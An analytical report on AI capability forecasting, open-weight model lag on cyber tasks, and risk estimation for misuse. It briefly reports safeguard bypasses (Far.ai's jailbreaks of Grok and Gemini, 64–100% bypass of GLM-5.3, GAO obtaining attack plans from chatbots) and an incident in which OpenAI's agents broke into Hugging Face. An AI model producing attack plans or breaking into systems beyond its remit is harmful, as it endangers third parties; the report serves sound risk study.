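Mythos 5 and then GPT-6 Astra beat Mythos Preview's score on CyScenarioBench, so progress in cyber capabilities did not pause after Mythos Preview. But a rise on one benchmark is not enough to tell whether the underlying rate of progress has changed.

The best evidence for a faster trend comes from one company, Anthropic, which gave METR access to unpublished information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

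Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind's own index rose at a steady rate over the same period, so the acceleration may not extend to the whole industry.

The two explanations can also both be right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published chart of Anthropic's models and thought the data fitted a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This informal forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but it shows how few public data points there are.

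Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four measures of capability and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable comparison, so the lack of a visible break is only weak evidence that progress stayed steady.

### Saturated tests and short task lists

A horizon is easiest to measure when a model passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. Once the model passes nearly every task, the estimate relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. That month, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

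AISI had the same problem with its cyber tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. These results cannot establish that the model is 80% reliable on long tasks. Even if the six were a random sample of such tasks, its true success rate could be as low as 54%, because a model with that rate would pass all six about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶).

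Adding longer tasks helps only if researchers know how long those tasks take people. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

These errors affect the length of a horizon more than its doubling time. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the line on the logarithmic chart keeps the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying the human times in METR's data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting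 for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is less reliable if the error grows with task length. Suppose a horizon seems to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time is 5.3 months. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

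### Computing limits, new versions and unreleased models

An AI agent's performance depends partly on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limits each attempt in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it leads the tests to understate what the models can do. The tests may also understate how fast models are improving, because recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did.

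Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the firm's recent doubling time of 5.7 months. An apparent jump between two models could therefore come entirely from a larger computing budget.

A model can also change while keeping its name. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved when it tested a later version, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. METR's public chart includes only an early version, so a reader who compares the two organisations' results may be comparing different models.

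METR's horizons are also for public models, and developers often have stronger models they have not released. If a company's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the internal models' horizons are a little more than twice as long. Measurement adds further delay, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and does not test every release. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it still had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

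### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can usually mark the results, but much real work is less clearly specified and harder to mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

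Other November results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5's came close. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

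A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can replace someone for ten hours. This is less reassuring for cybersecurity than for most other work, because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. Epoch AI says such tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Laboratory biology is harder to check automatically, and none of the published doubling times covers it. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though horizons there can be much longer or shorter. But the time a task takes people does not always show how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note, for example, that task length did little to predict whether a model would succeed in METR's tests of video understanding.

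### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI abilities can appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero or no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

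Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the overall score. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, many of the apparent jumps became gradual.

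Partial-credit tests can give early warning by revealing progress before a model completes a whole task. AISI's cyber ranges do this by counting the steps a model finishes. But for an attacker who needs every step to work, the model's usefulness can still jump suddenly. Testers also have to know which steps to measure, and may work that out only after a model has surprised them. Even gradual improvement with model size can look sudden to the public if a developer's next release is much larger than its last.

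Time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much warning to expect. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, a model's horizon has to double about 3.7 times for its success rate on a given task to rise from 10% to 50%. That takes 29 months at a doubling time of eight months, 17 months at 4.7 and 13 months at 3.6. If a model arrives seven months ahead of the 4.7-month trend, the warning falls from 17 months to ten.

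This warning is useful only if somebody runs the tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro could outscore the median virologist on troubleshooting questions for more than a year before SecureBio measured this ability, so it would have seemed new to anyone relying on published results.

### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been wrong in both directions. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from around the start of 2025, most of the biology and biosecurity experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, at least five years earlier than they expected. Forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were too high. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of novices who finished, but the group with AI finished slightly less often.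 Two cases are not enough to establish that forecasters generally underestimate how well models do on written tests and overestimate what people achieve with them in a laboratory. But other evidence also shows a gap between test scores and practical results, which makes the pattern believable.

Software forecasts have been easier to check, and people have made both kinds of mistake with them too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Growth that year was maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

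In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of about 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

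Cotra seems to have been right that her January median was too low, but she may have overcorrected. Faisal reports that in METR's November update, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That is at the top of her original middle range but well short of 100 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added much longer tasks, and a model's horizon might be different on the old ones. The estimate that changed her mind had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so that single result was weak grounds for so large a revision, though she also cited large software projects that AI agents had completed.

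Assessments of the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, depend heavily on the measure used. Naam calculates that its horizons are more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. But Mowshowitz, looking at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, thinks events are running several months ahead of the forecast. A forecast is therefore much easier to judge if it specifies the test, the success rate and the date in advance.

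## Estimating how soon a capability spreads

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor users, block requests and withdraw access. Those controls stop working once an open-weight model has the same capability. The time between the two releases, called the open-weight lag, therefore largely determines how long defenders have to prepare. On cyber tasks the lag was four to seven months in mid-2026, and it seems to have stayed in that range since. Engineers can fix a lot of software in that time, but developing a new vaccine would probably take longer.

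### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this preparation time an "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer can therefore be longer than the lag. If testers see a capability coming three months before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model has it five months after the closed one, defenders have eight months. The buffer can also disappear. SecureBio measured Gemini 1.5 Pro's virology skill more than a year after the model's release, when a seven-month lag would already have ended.

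Toner argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Training the world's best model costs more each year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. Controls on advanced chips can therefore limit who builds the most powerful models, but not who eventually gets a model that can help a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

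Toner still favours temporary restrictions because they give defenders more time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that limits on AI's capabilities need to go together with measures that help society cope once those capabilities spread. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. There would be no buffer at all if someone found a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking, because attackers would already have the weights.

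### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, matching each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading open-weight models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

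Both ends of the range come from tests of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks that test one skill at a time, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Individual hacking skills may therefore spread sooner than the ability to carry out a long attack. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

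The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The true lag may be slightly shorter than these figures suggest, because AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI's results also apply only to cyber tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of six months to a year for AI capabilities in general, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

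Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

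Low prices can partly make up for lower skill. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with a model that costs $85 per attempt, or 840 with one that costs $1.19. If the expensive model succeeded 30% of the time and the cheap one 1% of the time, either set of attempts would have at least a 98% chance of including a success. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. It also assumes that the cheap model can sometimes complete every step, because more attempts don't help if it always fails at one of them.

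### Checking the forecast for April's jump

AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The open-weight models it tested had caught up only with closed models released by February. Open-weight models could take longer to match a jump that depended on a method or computing power that other companies lacked.

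Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the lag is still four to seven months, the forecast is 7 August to 7 November 2026. Three Chinese open-weight models released since July help to check this forecast.

*Kimi K3* came too early and was not good enough. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had averaged and far below the 28.5 of the best US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. It therefore lagged the US models by about five months on average progress, but by only a little over three on first completion. Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits, and could not run its own code on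 any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so on 20 on average.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, is harder to place. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026), close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, but the testers used different set-ups. Anthropic's researchers thought GLM-5.3 had caught up in the most important respect. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having strong capabilities, like Mythos Preview, for building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts its own cyber models, so its researchers have a reason to emphasise the danger of an unrestricted one.

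GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that its score on Epoch AI's cyber index matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before the April jump. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 may well have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits without matching it at everything else.

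The best like-for-like comparison is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5, released in June, had scored higher than Mythos Preview on both OSS-Fuzz and CyScenarioBench. An open-weight model had therefore very probably reached the April level by 4 November, three days before the forecast window ended.

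Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out a considerable difference between the models. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

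| Open-weight model | Released | Test | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The Last Ones, average steps | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
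| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | AISI's new networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the lag is again four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

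### Copying, theft and falling costs

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can shorten the lag because the copying company does not have to rediscover everything. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American AI companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

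The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation of copying. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from the answers its developer collects, and Anthropic restricts access to its best cyber models. But a company that had put less effort into hacking skills would also produce a model with weak cyber results, so the scores are weak evidence of copying.

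Stopping distillation would not necessarily stop developers from catching up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. If this account is right, Moonshot made much of its progress between July and October by training an existing model further.

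*Theft of weights* would spread capabilities more abruptly, because someone who copied the file for a closed model would have all of its capabilities at once, without training anything. An intelligence service would probably keep the copy to itself, so the lag would fall to zero only for that government. A criminal group might sell the file or publish it. Published estimates of the lag count only official releases, so after an undetected theft, defenders would overestimate their remaining time by months.

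Falling costs eventually bring a capability to people who could not afford it at first. Toner notes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The newest open-weight models are still too large for such a laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming chip. This is a small obstacle for a serious attacker, who can rent larger machines. AISI spent only about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

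Attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards may not have to wait for an open-weight model. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of methods that did this across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike with an open-weight model, the company can repair a closed model after learning of the problem.

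### Delayed release

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security firms evaluated the model, then released them under a licence with few restrictions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching the model. A two-week delay adds about a tenth to a lag of four or five months.

Such a delay is useful for finding problems but is probably too short to fix them. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. Maintainers would have to check each report, write a fix and distribute it to users.

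A delay also gives the developer a last chance to change the model. Training it to refuse harmful requests gives weak protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can often reverse that training easily. The refusals may not work well even before that. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of the exploit-writing tasks it received as an agent.

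### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can try to keep the model from learning the skill instead of relying on refusals. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

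Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. That would matter in an attack with many steps. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of completing five in a row would fall from 61% to 35%. But an attacker who can retry several times would recover much of the difference.

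Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the weights came out. AISI's later tests support the view that the effect was limited. The released model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks.

Hacking is an especially hard skill to remove from a model because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that understands complicated code and can test its own work may rediscover some of what the missing material would have taught it. People with the weights can also train the model on hacking material. That takes more effort than reversing refusals, so data removal may delay less skilled attackers. Moonshot's scores do not show how long the delay would last, because the company measured the model's skill before release and not how much work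 it would take to restore it.

### Repair time and the PHP flaws

A five-month lag gives defenders enough time if they need one month to prepare, but not if they need a year. For software, they have to find the flaws, write patches and get people to install them. AI has most clearly sped up finding flaws, but installing the patches still depends on thousands of separate organisations.

The last stage can allow very little time, as it did with PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after using OpenAI and Google models to examine the code, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked before the patches were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access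 to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Researchers using AI found the flaws and reported them before any known attack. The months in which only closed models have a new capability are valuable for this kind of search. But once the flaws were public, website owners had days to respond, because working attacks appeared within five days of the fixes. By then, the open-weight lag offered no protection.

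The absence of mass attacks by 26 October is only mildly reassuring because it covers five days, and some owners take much longer to update. Suppose a million websites have a flaw, and each month the owners of half the sites still vulnerable install the fix. After five months, about 31,000 sites (3%) would remain exposed, and an attacker who searches automatically can concentrate on those.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that its head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different organisations. A technology company with skilled staff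 can start using a new model almost immediately, while a hospital may have to keep an old system running because its medical equipment depends on it.

### Why medical defences take longer

A software company can usually withdraw a patch that causes problems, but nobody can withdraw a vaccine from a person who has received it. Developers therefore have to test a vaccine's safety in people and wait to see whether their immune systems respond. Factories then have to make and check the doses, and health workers have to give them to one person at a time.

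AI may shorten the design stage, but most of the other stages depend on biology and physical production. Britain and the United States authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but it was still longer than the seven months at the top of AISI's range, and most people waited even longer for a dose.

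Developers also cannot start work on a vaccine until they know which threat it is for. An AI model's ability to help with virology might give a year's warning without anyone knowing which disease to prepare for. The buffer is therefore most useful for building general defences. Toner suggests antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, infrastructure for quickly increasing the supply of vaccines or treatments, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She describes these as illustrations, since she is not a biosecurity expert.

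Defences are slower in biology, and there is little reason to expect a longer lag between closed and open-weight models to make up for this. Zhang cites a test OpenAI ran in August 2025 before releasing an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Moonshot models that were already public did about as well. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biology, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received.

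These are written tests, and defenders have some extra time, not measured by the lag, because of the gap between written answers and laboratory results. The amount of extra time is uncertain because the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. When Toner wrote, she thought companies' tests already gave clear enough warning about AI helping novices make known pathogens, so by her definition the buffer for that capability had already begun.

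## Turning the evidence into an estimate of risk

A score of 54% on a virology test measures what a model can do, not the probability that it will help someone start an epidemic. The risk also depends on whether anyone wants to cause the harm, what other obstacles they face, how well defenders respond and how much damage follows. Analysts have methods for combining these factors, but most of the numbers they need do not come from AI tests, and some are little better than guesses.

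### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that researchers need both a sound threat model and a reliable test to judge whether AI increases biological risk. A threat model describes who might cause the harm and how AI would help them. The same score on a protein design test could matter a lot if the user is a government laboratory but hardly at all if it is a beginner working alone.

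The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) organises these questions with a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* covers the people or organisations that might cause harm, and their intentions and capabilities. *Vulnerability* means weaknesses in technology, infrastructure or institutions that let a threat succeed. *Consequence* is the resulting harm, such as deaths, economic disruption or a war that escalates.

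Most of the tests in biology and cybersecurity measure the capability part of threat. But AI can also create vulnerabilities by making systems more complex and harder to understand, and it can make the consequences worse by leaving people less time to respond.

### An actor's distance to harm

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's task to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The rungs are the actor's resources, including expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff. AI can supply some of the resources an actor lacks, and the risk depends heavily on which ones are still missing.

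How much AI helps someone build a nuclear weapon depends on what they already have. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or uranium, so it leaves an ordinary person about as far from a bomb as before. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has many of the other things it needs. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower the remaining technical barriers for such states and might also make a secret programme harder to detect.

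CSIS wants tests of dangerous capabilities to specify the harm, who would cause it, what they already have, and which obstacle AI weakens. The tests should also report how much AI changes speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or the expertise required, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. Few published results cover all of this. A typical benchmark score describes the model's skill in detail but omits the actor and the remaining obstacles, which readers most need to estimate risk.

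### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose two groups a year seriously attempt a cyberattack intended to shut down essential services. AI raises the chance that a group has the necessary skill from 10% to 40%, and everything else stays the same.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the group has the skill | 10% | 40% |
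| Chance that it gets access to the target | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that nobody detects it in time | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that defenders fail to contain the damage | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from a successful attack | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Expected successful attacks per year** | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| **Expected loss per year** | $60 million | $240 million |

The first two rows make up the threat, the next three make up the vulnerability, and the loss is the consequence. A successful attack would happen about once every 42 years on average with AI and once every 167 years without it.

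An error in any factor changes the result in the same proportion, however carefully the other factors are estimated. If AI had raised the chance of having the skill to only 20%, the expected loss with AI would be $120 million, half the figure in the table.

The example also shows that AI can add only so much risk through skill alone. The chance that a group has the skill cannot exceed 100%, so even a model that gave every group the full skill could raise the expected loss at most tenfold, to $600 million. It would add nothing for groups already certain to have the skill. A model that makes people 20 times as good at a test task therefore does not necessarily make an attack 20 times as likely.

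The estimate of $240 million looks much more precise than it is, because every factor behind it is uncertain. Suppose the estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7, so the expected loss with AI could be anywhere from $36 million to $1.6 billion. If all three estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true figure would be 27 times as high, or about $6.5 billion.

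### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the chances in the table assumes they are independent. But people who know how to attack an industry's systems may have learned by working in that industry, which also gives them access.

In the table, ten of every 100 groups have the skill and 30 have access. If skill and access are independent, three groups have both. But if every skilled group also has access, ten have both, and the expected loss without AI is $200 million instead of $60 million. AI then gives the skill to 30 of the 90 unskilled groups. Only 20 of those 90 have access, so about seven of the newly skilled groups can use it. The expected loss rises to about $333 million, which is 1.7 times the loss without AI rather than four times. In this case, the simple formula understates the risk without AI and overstates how much AI adds.

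Dependence can also make AI's effect larger. Groups tend to avoid plans that look hopeless, so a tool that improves their chances may lead more of them to try. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity, and notes that increases in all three compound. In the invented example, if AI made success four times as likely, doubled the number of attempts and made each success 1.5 times as costly, the expected loss would rise twelvefold, to $720 million.

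Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose one power company in ten has a 40% chance of failing under attack and the others have a 2% chance. The average is 5.8%, but an attacker who can identify the weak company has a 40% chance of success. If that company improves its defences, the attacker may choose another, so the risk may fall by less than the formula implies.

The formula works least well when no person intends the harm. The Federation of American Scientists notes that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into a threat, which makes threats and vulnerabilities harder to distinguish. Estimating the number of hostile groups would have given no warning of the Hugging Face incident, for example, because none was involved.

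### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk without it. In the first version of the example, it is $240 million minus $60 million, or $180 million a year. This is usually the right figure for deciding whether to release a model, because the $60 million would remain even if the model were withheld.

How much risk a model adds depends on what attackers could use without it. If they could use an equally capable open-weight model, one more model adds little risk. But a company that compares each release only with the previous one can miss a large total increase. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

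Forecasters can estimate marginal risk more easily when data on the harm already exist. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. That figure compares two speeds of progress, so it does not measure the total effect of AI. It also covers mostly ordinary crime, which can increase a lot without making a catastrophe more likely.

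### How much is known about intent

Terrorists are interested in AI. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. She reports that the group uses it in combat and in daily operations. She also describes a November 2026 report in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

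The audit is good evidence that safeguards on those products can fail, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, since Juelich's account gives no comparison with what the investigators could have planned without AI. An attacker with a plan would also still have to do most of the practical work.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds that many of the uses people fear remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

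These findings are fairly consistent, since a group that uses AI to plan raids or write propaganda does not necessarily want to start an epidemic, which could kill its own members and supporters. Such groups' past preference for convenient tools over sophisticated weapons is reassuring for now, but AI itself is becoming cheap, accessible and reliable. If AI made a previously difficult attack easy, the same preference would count in favour of that attack.

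### Estimating harm that has never happened

Counting past attacks is a poor way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe because there have been so few catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem. Analysts may not have thought of some possible disasters at all, and they can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is about the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

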